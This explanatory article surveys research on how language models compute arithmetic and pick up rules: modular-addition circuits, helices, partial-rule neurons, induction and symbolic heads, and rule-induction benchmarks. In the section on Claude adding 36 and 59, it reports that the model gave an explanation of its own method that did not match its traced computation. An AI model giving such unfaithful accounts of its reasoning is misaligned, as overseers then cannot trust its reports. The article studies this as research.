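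Kambhampati argues that a language model is unlikely to work through the steps before giving a solution, because that is much harder than guessing the solution. For some problems, theory suggests that guessing is harder. Feng and colleagues proved that a small transformer can write out the solution to an arithmetic problem that a much larger one could not answer immediately, and the models they trained learned to do so. Approximate retrieval also does not easily explain success on long sequences of random shuffles, since almost none of them can have appeared in training. Kambhampati does not consider the question closed, and his hypothesis may describe some tasks better than others.

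Sébastien Bubeck says that OpenAI's model reasons as a person would. As evidence, he points to the model's chain of thought for a geometry problem it solved in 2026, which OpenAI published and which he says anyone can read. But the published text was a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model. Even the raw text would show only that the model can write a human-like argument, because the network might have reached its answer in another way. Bubeck's general complaint about the critics is stronger, because the researchers whom Quanta Magazine interviewed all accepted that failures of small open models may not carry over to the best commercial ones.

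### Unfaithful text and hidden rules

A network can follow a rule that its text does not show. The clearest example is the model that wrote only dots. There are 10³⁶ possible lists of twelve three-digit numbers, and the model trained on 10 million examples, so it cannot have memorized the answers. It must have had a general method for finding three numbers that add up to zero, but the dots show no sign of it. A model can also add two numbers by one method and then describe a different one. People do something similar when they notice a grammatical mistake but state the wrong rule or cannot state one at all.

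When a model's written reasoning is unfaithful, we know that its explanation is unreliable, but not whether the network used a rule, a memorized answer or a mixture of the two. Much of this remains uncertain even when the reasoning is faithful, because a model may need every step it writes and still only be putting new numbers into a template.

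## What does a network compute when it does arithmetic?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's weights and internal values to try to work out the steps of its calculation, because neither a correct sum nor the model's own explanation reliably shows how it found the answer. Arithmetic suits this work because problems are easy to generate and answers are easy to check.

### Grokking

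In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The numbers from 0 to 112 form 12,769 ordered pairs. The researchers trained the network over and over on the same 30 percent of these pairs, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest.

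The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to show that 5 comes between 4 and 6. Nobody gave it the rule, so it could learn only from a partly filled addition table.

The network soon gave the right answer for every training pair but did badly on the others, because it had memorized the training answers. After around 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose steeply to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking, a term introduced in a 2022 paper by Power and colleagues. Memorized answers don't help with unseen pairs, so the network must have found a more general method.

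### Addition on a circle

Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns numbers into angles. If the numbers from 0 to p − 1 are spaced evenly around a circle (p is 113 in their experiment), each step from one number to the next is a turn of 2π/p radians, or 360/p degrees. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. Because a full turn leads back to the start, the result is the sum modulo p.

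The network can also use larger steps, each k times as long, where k is a whole number called the frequency. The angle for the number a is then wa, with w = 2πk/p. The network represents this angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. It adds the angles for a and b using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

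sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives every possible answer c a score, using a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. This happens when c equals a + b, or differs from it by a multiple of p, so the correct answer gets the highest score. The network adds the scores from several frequencies and outputs the answer with the highest total.

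For example, if p = 5, a = 3 and b = 4, the sum is 7, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. With k = 1, each step is 72 degrees, so 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288. The two angles add up to 504 degrees, which is one full turn plus 144, the angle for 2. The scores for k = 1, and for a second circle with k = 2, are as follows.

| Possible answer c | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 2 | Total |
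|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

One circle is enough to find the answer here, but the second increases the answer's lead over the others. The extra circles matter more when p is large because, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, answers close to the right one also score high when there is only one circle. With p = 113 and k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, so a little noise could make the network choose the wrong one. The network Nanda and colleagues studied relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2.

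### Evidence from removing parts of the network

The formula, a weighted sum of the five cosines, accounts for 95 percent of the variation in the network's scores. A formula can fit a network's outputs without describing how the network works, so Nanda and colleagues also removed parts of the calculation. Removing any of the five frequencies made the answers clearly worse. Keeping only those five cut the network's average error, which was already tiny, by 70 percent.

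They did a similar test on the network's 512 neurons, which process the numbers after the attention step. According to the formula, the final scores should depend on only ten combinations of the neurons' values, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the error. Removing them raised the average penalty to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 (ln 113) from giving all 113 answers equal probability, so the circles produce the answers.

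Nanda and colleagues then applied such tests to the network at different points in training. Until about pass 1,400, it only memorized. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it relied more and more on the circles, although its accuracy on unseen pairs was still low. That accuracy jumped afterward, as the network lost its memorized answers. The likely cause is weight decay, a part of the training procedure that steadily shrinks the weights. The circles need smaller weights than the memorized table does, so weight decay favors them. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks did not grok.

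For thousands of passes, the test score understated what the network had learned. This fits well with Millière and Rathkopf's suggestion that memorized answers can interfere with a general method.

### Clocks and pizzas

Other networks learn modular addition differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. A standard one-layer transformer used the method above, which they call the clock. In a second network, they fixed the attention so that it always gave both numbers equal weight. This network also placed the numbers on circles, but used the midpoint between the two points instead of adding their angles.

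On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 5 lies in the direction of 3, and so does the midpoint between 2 and 4. Both pairs add up to 6. The numbers 7 and 11 also add up to 6 on a clock, and their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the center. A network can therefore find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is closest to. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza, which gave the method its name.

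This method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is at the center, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are different. In the formula, the pizza's score is the clock's score multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is zero when the numbers are exactly opposite. When Zhong and colleagues left the pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8 percent of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4 percent, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The clock network got every sum right with three circles.

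The clock algorithm has to multiply values that depend on the two inputs, which attention can do. The pizza algorithm only needs absolute values, which simple neurons can easily compute. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and others learned arrangements that were not circles. Networks trained on the same examples can therefore learn different methods, depending on details of their design, and high test accuracy does not show which method a network learned.

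### Is there one method behind the variants?

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the clock to other mathematical groups, which are sets of operations that can be combined and undone. Their main example was combining two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, which is the same task as tracking five cups through two shuffles. They argue that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix (a grid of numbers) and multiplies the matrices for a and b. It then scores each answer c by multiplying the result by the matrix for the reverse of c and adding up the diagonal entries. This total is largest when c equals the combination of a and b, because the reverse of c then undoes that combination. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the total is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock is a special case.

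Chughtai and colleagues found that networks trained from different random starting points used different sets of matrices and learned them in different orders. They concluded that networks share a family of methods, but that which circuit each one learns is somewhat arbitrary.

Stander and colleagues studied the same task in 2024 and disagreed. They argue that the network sorts the rearrangements into subsets called cosets and identifies which cosets contain the answer. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose that a similar idea explains how networks do modular addition, including both the clock and pizza algorithms.

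McCracken and colleagues start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. The theorem does not help directly with 59 or 113, which are prime, but they argue that networks use an approximate version. A neuron responds to numbers that are close together on its circle, which narrows down the possible answers. Neurons with other frequencies narrow them down differently, until only the right answer fits well with all the neurons. If neurons follow simple waves, the theory predicts that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of p. Networks with one to four layers roughly matched this prediction.

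Whether this settles the dispute depends on how detailed a description should be. In a coarse description, clocks and pizzas are the same, because both combine several approximate clues about the answer. But a single pizza, unlike a single clock, fails on opposite numbers, so anyone who wants to predict a network's errors still needs to know which it uses. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the many groups between modular addition and rearrangements.

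The way researchers represent numbers can also hide a network's method. Earlier researchers had found no simple pattern of frequencies in networks that multiply modulo a prime. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a pattern appears if each number is written as a power of the same base. Modulo 5, for example, 4 is 2² and 3 is 2³, because 8 leaves a remainder of 3. Adding the exponents gives 2⁵ = 32, which leaves a remainder of 2, as does 4 × 3 = 12. Writing the numbers this way turns multiplication into addition, which the network can do on circles.

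### Ordinary addition in small networks

Longer numbers are harder to add because a digit of the answer can depend on a carry from the digits to its right. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, found that a one-layer transformer trained on such sums handles the digits in parallel and uses different methods for different positions. The model had trouble with one rare kind of sum.

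A small network can also reuse what it has learned. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a transformer whose addition method the researchers had fully checked. They placed it inside a larger untrained network and trained the combined network on addition and subtraction, and it used the addition circuits extensively for both.

### Waves and partial rules in language models

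Developers do not train general language models on a single addition table, so these models may not learn anything as neat. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied three open models with 6 to 8 billion weights: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. On sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, they got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 percent right, respectively.

All three models represent a number partly by its size and partly by its position on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The position on the 10-number circle gives the last digit, and the position on the 2-number circle shows whether the number is odd or even. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the shape a helix because it winds around while moving along a line.

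Researchers tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by giving it a sum with the wrong first number, then replacing its internal values for that number with the helix for the right one. This moved the model almost as far towards the right answer as using the real values from the correct sum (7.21 compared with 8.34 on their scale). A polynomial with the same number of terms moved it only 3.09. The model's attention heads bring the helices for the two numbers together, neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

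Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the clock method. The evidence for the circles is strong, but they could not isolate the step in which GPT-J combines two helices into one. They also acknowledge that the models may use other methods as well, particularly Llama, where the helix for the sum had less influence.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) had described two of the same models, along with Llama 3 8B and 70B, quite differently. It found that a small share of neurons does most of the arithmetic, about 200 in each of the later layers for each operation. Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and others may respond because the first number is even. Each neuron makes some answers a little more likely, and their combined effect makes 158 the most likely. Nikankin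 and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and matched 91 percent of the important neurons in Llama 3 8B to a type of rule.

They tested the idea by switching off neurons. For each sum the model had solved, they chose neurons whose rules applied to it. Switching these off lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons with unrelated rules. When Llama 3 8B got a sum wrong, it usually had relevant neurons, but they gave the right answer too little support.

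Nikankin and colleagues also examined Pythia-6.9B at several points in its training. The partial rules built up gradually and already explained most of the model's arithmetic at the first checkpoint where it could add well. They found no sign of the change seen in grokking, where one method replaces another.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They replaced parts of the network with an approximate copy made of units called features, which are easier to interpret than neurons. One set of features estimated the size of the sum, combining "about 36" and "about 60" into "about 92". Another set looked up the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

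When the researchers suppressed the feature for 6 + 9, the model's answers spread over several neighboring numbers, as one would expect if only the estimate remained. When they suppressed the features for the approximate size, the part that finds the last digit worked as before. The method works as long as the estimate is off by less than five. A larger error could produce an answer with the right last digit that is wrong by ten.

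However, when asked how it had got 95, Claude said it had used the school method, adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The researchers traced the answer in this conversation too and found the same features as before, with no sign of carrying. Claude's explanation need not be a deliberate lie. The model probably learned to explain addition from texts that teach the school method and learned to add by predicting the next token correctly, and nothing in that training requires its explanation to match its calculation.

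The lookup for 6 + 9 is a small rule that the model applies to very different content, once another part of the network has detected that the text calls for addition. It became active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict the minute when a measurement would end, and in references to scientific papers. For example, volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, which the model can calculate by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 feature with one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

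### One mechanism for numbers, months and hours

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports more extensive reuse in Llama 3.1 8B. To answer questions such as which month comes six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It does not add on a circle of 12, even though it represents the months on one.

Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying internal values between questions. Copying values from "6 + 8" into an unrelated question about months made the model answer February, and copying values from the question about August into an unrelated sum made it answer 14. When they copied values from month questions into sums, the model gave the predicted number in a little over 60 percent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. For month questions the model had got wrong, such as twenty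 months after October, the copied values still produced the correct sum, here 30, in 63 percent of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but made a mistake converting the sum to a month.

The network does much of its arithmetic in 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of those in their layer. Switching them off lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 percent. Switching off all the others in the layer instead lowered it only to 86 percent. Almost all the neurons that matter for calculations with months, weekdays and hours are among these 28.

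These neurons fall into groups whose activity repeats every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, and each group computes the sum's position on its own circle. One neuron in the group for 2 also follows a simple rule, responding when two even numbers make an even sum. Switching off this neuron and its counterpart for odd sums made neighboring answers more likely. Partial rules and circles can therefore be two ways of describing the same neurons, at least for addition in this model. Partial rules can form a general method if they cover every case and together leave only one answer.

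Feucht and colleagues studied only one model closely, and only on addition questions, and they did not trace how the model turns 14 into February. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that a circuit this general is a reason to trust the model on new addition problems, provided the model keeps using the circuit and the circuit controls the answer. This condition matters because most models could hardly add at all when Yan and colleagues replaced the digits with arbitrary symbols. The new symbols may not have produced the internal values that the addition neurons need, though nobody has tested this.

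Reuse is also limited within a model. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) compared the circuits that five models use for sentences and for arithmetic expressions, and found that they were largely separate. One circuit could in principle analyze both, since both can have parts nested inside other parts.

### Exact structure and partial rules

The network that learned addition modulo 113 learned an exact structure from 30 percent of the addition table, and researchers know in detail how it uses that structure to fill in the rest. This disproves the claim that transformers can only match new problems to stored examples. But the network is tiny and went through the same few thousand examples thousands of times, so we can't infer from it how often large models learn anything so exact.

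Evidence from large models suggests that they often rely on overlapping partial rules. These rules are still a form of abstraction. For example, the rule that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5 applies to 200 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, whatever their tens digits are. But such rules can be reliable for common sums and much less reliable for others. Nearly all of this evidence comes from short sums in which each number is a single token, so it does not explain how Minerva got most ten-digit sums right.

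In all of these cases, training built the method into the weights. A model that picks up a rule from a few examples in its prompt has to do so without changing its weights.

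## How does a transformer pick up a rule from its prompt?

Anything a model picks up from its prompt must be in the numbers it computes for each position in the text. Attention heads, the units in each layer that move information between positions, do much of this computation.

### Induction heads

The simplest known circuit for this completes a repeated sequence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) illustrates it with the string ABCAB, after which the model should predict C. The circuit uses two attention heads, the second in a later layer than the first. The first head passes information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C also records that B came before it. When the model reaches the next B, the second head, called an induction head, finds the position that records a preceding B and copies its token, C, to the output.

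The circuit also works for words the model has never seen. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Gain New Understanding From Simple AI* gives the example of a sentence that begins with a Doctor Smith and later breaks off after "Doctor". A transformer with only one layer of heads can supply "Smith" because it has learned that names like Smith follow "Doctor", but it fails if the name is Gigamuru. A two-layer model can copy "Gigamuru" because its induction head only looks for whatever followed "Doctor" last time.

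An induction head can therefore apply its rule to any token, but the rule is always the same and needs an exact match earlier in the text. In "la li la, ti ro ti, ne mo", the third syllable of each finished group repeats the first, so the next syllable should be "ne". An induction head has no earlier "mo" to match, and copying from the finished groups doesn't help because neither contains "ne". To continue the pattern, a model has to use the only thing "la" and "ti" have in common, their place in the group.

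### From syllables to variables

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how Meta's open model Llama3-70B picks up a rule from examples. Each prompt had two complete examples of one rule, either ABA (la li la) or ABB (la li li), and a third example without its last token. The researchers used random English tokens instead of syllables, and no token appeared in more than one example. The model completed 95 percent of 2,000 prompts correctly. Choosing at random between the third example's two tokens would have given about 50 percent.

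Memorized sequences cannot explain this score. Even with only 10,000 tokens to choose from, there would be about 10²⁴ ways to pick the six different tokens in a prompt, so almost none of these prompts can have appeared in training.

Yang and colleagues propose that the model works in three stages. In the early layers, what they call symbol abstraction heads compare the tokens within each example. In "la li la", the last syllable matches the first, so the heads pass on the first syllable's place in the group rather than the syllable itself. The last syllable of "ti ro ti" gets the same label, which we can call A. In "la li li", the last syllable would get the label B.

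In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads use these labels to continue the pattern. Both finished examples end in A, so the heads predict that the third will too. Retrieval heads in later layers then find the syllable with the label A in the unfinished example, which is "ne". This is similar to how a computer program uses a variable's name to fetch its value.

### Testing the three stages

To test this account, Yang and colleagues copied internal values from one prompt into another. They used two kinds of prompt pairs, shown here with syllables.

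| Test | Prompt that receives the values | Prompt that supplies them | Answer if the values carry the role | Answer if they carry the syllable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | la li la, ti ro ti, ne mo | li la la, ro ti ti, mo ne | mo | ne |
| Syllable | la li la, ti ro ti, ne mo | la li la, ti ro ti, mo ne | ne | mo |

The role test ruled out mere copying. The two prompts follow different rules, but the correct answer to both is "ne", and their finished examples end in the same syllables. Copying a syllable from one prompt to the other would therefore not change the model's answer. If the values instead encode the rule that the last syllable repeats the second, the model should switch to "mo", which is the wrong answer to both prompts.

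The researchers measured how far each change moved the model's preference from "ne" to "mo". If "ne" led by 5 points before the change and "mo" led by 2 points after, the effect would be 7 points. They averaged the effects over 20 prompts that the model had answered correctly.

The effects appeared in the predicted layers and positions. Copied values changed the role in the early layers at the last token of each finished example, and in the middle layers at the end of the prompt. In later layers, also at the end of the prompt, they changed the token itself. Relatively few heads produced these effects. As expected, the symbol abstraction heads attended from the third token to the first under the rule ABA and from the third to the second under ABB.

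Yang and colleagues then switched off heads, starting with those that had the largest effects. For each of the three types, the probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. When they switched off the heads with the smallest effects in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to get the same result.

Ordinary induction heads do not explain the results. How strongly a head acted as a symbolic induction head barely correlated with how well it matched repeated random tokens (0.13), so different heads seem to perform the two functions.

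The labels are not perfectly abstract. The outputs of the first two types of heads were similar mainly when the roles matched, but they also kept some information about the particular token. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could be why language models, like people, reason better about some content than other content.

They also say their results conflict with Kambhampati's view that language models are engines of approximate retrieval. They have a good case on this task, since the answer depends on a relation between tokens that almost certainly never appeared together in training. But the model had only two rules to choose between, and both patterns had probably appeared many times in training. The experiment is therefore strong evidence of abstraction but weaker evidence of rule induction, because the model may only have had to recognise which of two familiar patterns the examples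 followed.

### Function vectors

Symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads that researchers had already linked to learning from examples. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found that certain heads carry a compact representation of the task that a prompt demonstrates, such as naming a country's capital. To extract it, researchers average each head's output over many prompts for the task, then add these averages to get a function vector. When they add this vector to the model's internal values, the model can do the task without useful examples in the prompt.

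In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested this in 12 open models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They shuffled the answers in the prompt's examples so that the examples no longer showed the task. Adding the function vector restored most of the lost accuracy in nearly all the models.

Yin and Steinhardt also compared function-vector heads with induction heads, which many researchers had considered the main mechanism of in-context learning. Removing the function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on tasks with ten examples. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, provided the researchers kept the heads that belonged to both groups.

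*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) seems to contradict this. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights did no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse. But the task was to predict sequences of synthetic tokens, where it helps to look up what followed the same token earlier. This helps less with naming the capital of a country that the prompt has not mentioned before. So which heads matter seems to depend on what the prompt asks for.

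The two mechanisms may still be related. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads first behaved like induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction. They speculate that simple copying helps a network learn the more abstract mechanism.

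In Llama3-70B, Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between how strongly a head contributed to function vectors and how strongly it acted as a symbolic induction head. For the prompt about "ne" and "mo", the function vector would in effect be an instruction to repeat the first item. For a prompt about capitals, it may only identify a relation the model learned in training. The same heads could therefore serve both task recognition and rule induction, so finding a function vector does not show which one the model is doing.

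### Learning a function from examples

Numerical functions make it easier to tell whether a network is learning a rule from its prompt or recalling one from training, because researchers can control exactly which functions it is trained on. In 2022, Shivam Garg and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on prompts that listed inputs with the values of an unknown function, followed by a new input. The function changed from prompt to prompt. For example, the pairs (1, 5), (2, 7) and (4, 11) fit the function 2x + 3, so the value for 10 is 23. For linear functions of several variables, the trained networks predicted new values about as accurately as least squares, the standard statistical method for fitting such functions.

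Later research showed that this depends on how many functions the network has trained on. *To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2023 study in which Raventós and colleagues found that networks trained on only a few linear functions treat each new prompt as a case of one of those functions. Networks trained on enough functions learn a general method, close to a standard variant of least squares, that also works on new functions. For example, if a network has trained only on lines with slopes of 1, 2 and 5, and the examples in a prompt have a slope of 3, it will try to explain them with those slopes. Only a network trained on enough slopes learns to induce a rule of this kind, which lets it work out the new slope.

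### What makes the mechanisms appear

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) asked a similar question about the ABA and ABB rules. Taylor Webb also worked on the Llama3-70B research. Li and Webb trained networks from scratch, most with the GPT-2 Small design, which has 12 layers and fewer than 100 million weights. Each prompt had one finished example and the first two tokens of another.

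To test whether a network represents the rule separately from the tokens, Li and Webb averaged its internal values at the third token over 1,000 prompts for each rule. On new prompts, they subtracted the average for one rule and added the average for the other, without changing any tokens. The flip rate is the share of these prompts on which the network then gave the other rule's answer. A high flip rate means the same change works regardless of the tokens, which is good evidence that the network encodes the role as a variable.

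| What varied in training | Less variety | Flip rate (%) | More variety | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of different prompts | 200 | near 0 | 100,000 | 100 |
| Number of different tokens | 50 | 0 | 500 | close to 100 |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5 | 10 | 95 |
| Share of tokens tied to one role | all | near 0 | none | 98 |

In the last row, "tied" means that a token appeared only as A or only as B during training. A network can then succeed by learning which tokens are As, without comparing tokens. Li and Webb tested for this by reversing the roles. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens did well on ordinary new prompts but failed the reversed test if all tokens had been tied. Networks with a large vocabulary passed it regardless of how many tokens had been tied.

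A network can therefore be highly accurate without having a variable. With 100 tokens and two rules, the networks solved new prompts while their flip rate was still 5 percent. That rate rose sharply only after much more training, a delay similar to grokking. A much smaller network, with about half a million weights, did not go through this phase. Li and Webb think it was too small for the statistical solution that the larger networks learned first.

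The follow-up reproduced only part of what Yang and colleagues had found. The small transformers developed symbol abstraction heads, three of them in one layer, but not the other two types of head. Instead, they applied the rule by storing the two tokens of the unfinished example separately and rearranging them so that the output layer read the right one.

Multilayer perceptrons, which have no attention, also reached a flip rate of 100 percent, but they took about twice as many training steps. Li and Webb conclude that varied data matters more than the transformer's design. A high flip rate therefore shows that a network has a variable for the rule, but not that it uses the same mechanism as Llama3-70B.

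### Symbols that training never included

A harder test of abstraction uses symbols that were absent from training. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) studies this with templates, which are strings with placeholders. For example, the template αα has the label +1 and αβ has the label −1. If a network trains on AA, BB, AB and BA, it must label CC as +1 and CD as −1 to show that it has learned the relation.

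They proved that a sufficiently wide transformer learns to do this for any set of templates, as long as no string fits two of them and the training data is large and varied enough. With a probability close to 1, the error on a string of new symbols is at most

C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

Here n is the number of training examples, δ is a small allowed chance of failure, and C is a constant that depends on the task. The diversity ρ is 1 divided by the highest probability that any one symbol fills a placeholder in an example. If an example has two placeholders filled from m equally likely symbols, that probability is 2/m, so ρ is m/2. Making the second term ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many symbols. Adding examples that use the same symbols does not shrink this term.

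Multilayer perceptrons cannot do this, however much training data they get. Roughly, such a network measures the similarity of two strings by counting the positions where they have the same symbol. CC and CD share no symbols with the training strings, so by this measure they are equally dissimilar to all of them. Attention compares the symbols within a string, so it can detect that the two symbols in CC match. This is consistent with Li and Webb's results, because they tested perceptrons on new combinations of tokens from the training vocabulary.

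The theorem covers only a one-layer transformer of unlimited width in which training changes only the last layer. It gives no value for C, so we cannot use it to calculate how much data a real model needs. Boix-Adserà and colleagues found in experiments that ordinary small transformers needed surprisingly many examples to learn even very simple tasks. Adding a trainable number to each head made matching symbols easier to detect and reduced the number of examples needed by about a factor of ten. Guan and Bradic (2026), in *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter*, add that success depends on which training examples share symbols, as well as on the number of symbols.

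The theorem also applies only when the answer is a number. If the network has to output the new symbol, even copying it can fail. Lazić and colleagues found one reason in small transformers trained on logic problems such as "If A then B. A. Is B true?" During training, the internal codes for unused symbols became almost identical, so the network could hardly tell them apart. Keeping the codes fixed from the start solved most of the problem. The 99 tokens that Google left unused in its Gemma 3 models also have codes that are more alike than those of ordinary tokens, though less so in the larger models. This problem is unlikely to explain failures with letters or common symbols, which appear constantly in training data.

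### Algebra with changing symbols

Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, gave a small transformer a richer structure to work out. Each prompt listed up to 200 products (e.g. kb = i) from groups with at most ten elements, such as the integers under addition modulo 7. The researchers reassigned the letters for every prompt, so a letter had meaning only through the products in which it appeared. The network nearly always gave the right product for two letters, even when the prompt did not show them multiplied in either order. It also did well on groups of eight elements that were not in its training data.

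When symbols have fixed meanings, networks learn modular addition by placing numbers on circles. This network instead used rules about symbols, and could, for example, find an answer by elimination. In a group of three elements x, y and z, if xx = y and xy = z, then xz must be x, because each element can appear only once as a product of x. Todd and colleagues confirmed that the network used elimination by changing the internal values that represent the possible answers and those already ruled out, which changed its answer as predicted.

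The network copied answers using one attention head, which searched the prompt for an earlier instance of the same product or, if there was none, for its reverse. The head almost always promoted the answer it found there. An answer copied from the reverse can be wrong, because ab and ba are different in some groups.

The network was much worse at combining facts. If cd = b, ac = e and ed = f, then ab must be f, because a(cd) is the same as (ac)d. On problems like this, it was right only about 60 percent of the time, compared with at least 97 percent on the other kinds when the prompt had 50 products.

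### How far this reaches

Longer reasoning depends on such chains, and *Deductive Logic in Language Models* (2025) offers some evidence that simple heads can contribute to them. The model had to decide whether one implication follows from five others, given in mixed order. For example, A → E follows from A → B, B → C, C → D and D → E. Induction heads were crucial to the model's deductions, which makes sense because each step requires finding what follows a given letter. But the prompt contained all the rules, and the longest chain had five steps.

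Nobody has shown that the attention heads in Llama3-70B that continue "ne mo" also help a model work through a long proof, where it must choose among many possible rules and keep track of what it has already proved. The evidence comes from open models and from small networks trained for this research. The strongest commercial models may use the same mechanisms for harder rules, or they may try out one rule after another in their written reasoning.

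## Can models work out a rule nobody has told them?

The circuit in Llama3-70B that binds tokens to roles selected between only two familiar patterns. A better test of rule induction uses an unstated rule that the model is unlikely to have seen before, and gives the model only examples or the results of its own experiments.

### Redefined arithmetic

*MatheMagic* takes calculations from the GSM8K word problems and changes them using one of nine hidden rules. One rule adds 5 to every result, so 123 + 10 equals 138. Another reverses the digits of both numbers, adds them, and reverses the answer, so 123 + 10 becomes 321 + 1 = 322, which gives 223. Other rules swap the meanings of + and × or write the result in a different base. A program picks details such as the added constant at random, so models cannot have memorized the questions, and the answers they remember from ordinary arithmetic are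 usually wrong.

Models answered the questions either with examples and no explanation, or with an explanation and no examples.

| Model | 8 examples (%) | 512 examples (%) | Rule stated, no examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.7 | 87.7 | 83.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.3 | 47.3 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 40.9 | 51.3 | 81.7 |

A model that ignored the examples would still score about 20 percent, because some answers stay the same (2 + 2 and 2 × 2 are both 4).

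Most models did better when told the rule than when given 512 examples. GPT-5, a reasoning model, was the exception, scoring four points higher with the examples. That lead is probably real, because its scores from examples varied by only about one point between test sets. Perhaps GPT-5 could use the examples to check its reading of the rule, which it couldn't do with a short description.

With 512 examples, Qwen2.5 72B got 24.9 percent of the reversed-digit questions right, and 85.3 percent when the prompt also stated the rule, so it was much better at applying the rule than finding it. When the rule was to write the result in another base, stating it raised the score only from 36.0 to 43.6 percent, so much of the difficulty was in the conversion. By contrast, two studies from 2024 had found that models are better at proposing rules than at following them. Whether finding or following a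 rule looks harder may depend on which rules are tested.

Models also had trouble replacing the usual meanings of symbols with new ones. After eight examples in which the operation symbols had swapped meanings, Qwen2.5 72B scored 28.8 percent. It scored 96.4 percent when meaningless letters stood for the operations instead, as in 5 A 4. The low scores on redefined arithmetic therefore understate how well the model can connect a new symbol to an operation. But the easier task with letters is close to recognition, since the model only has to identify an operation it has already learned.

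With few examples, a wrong answer may come from a different rule that fits just as well, as with the series 2, 4, 8. To measure this, the researchers had another model turn each explanation into a small program and checked whether the program reproduced all the examples and the answer given. Accepting every rule that passed raised GPT-5's score by 59 points with one example, but by almost nothing with 16 or more, so errors there are failures to find a rule that fits.

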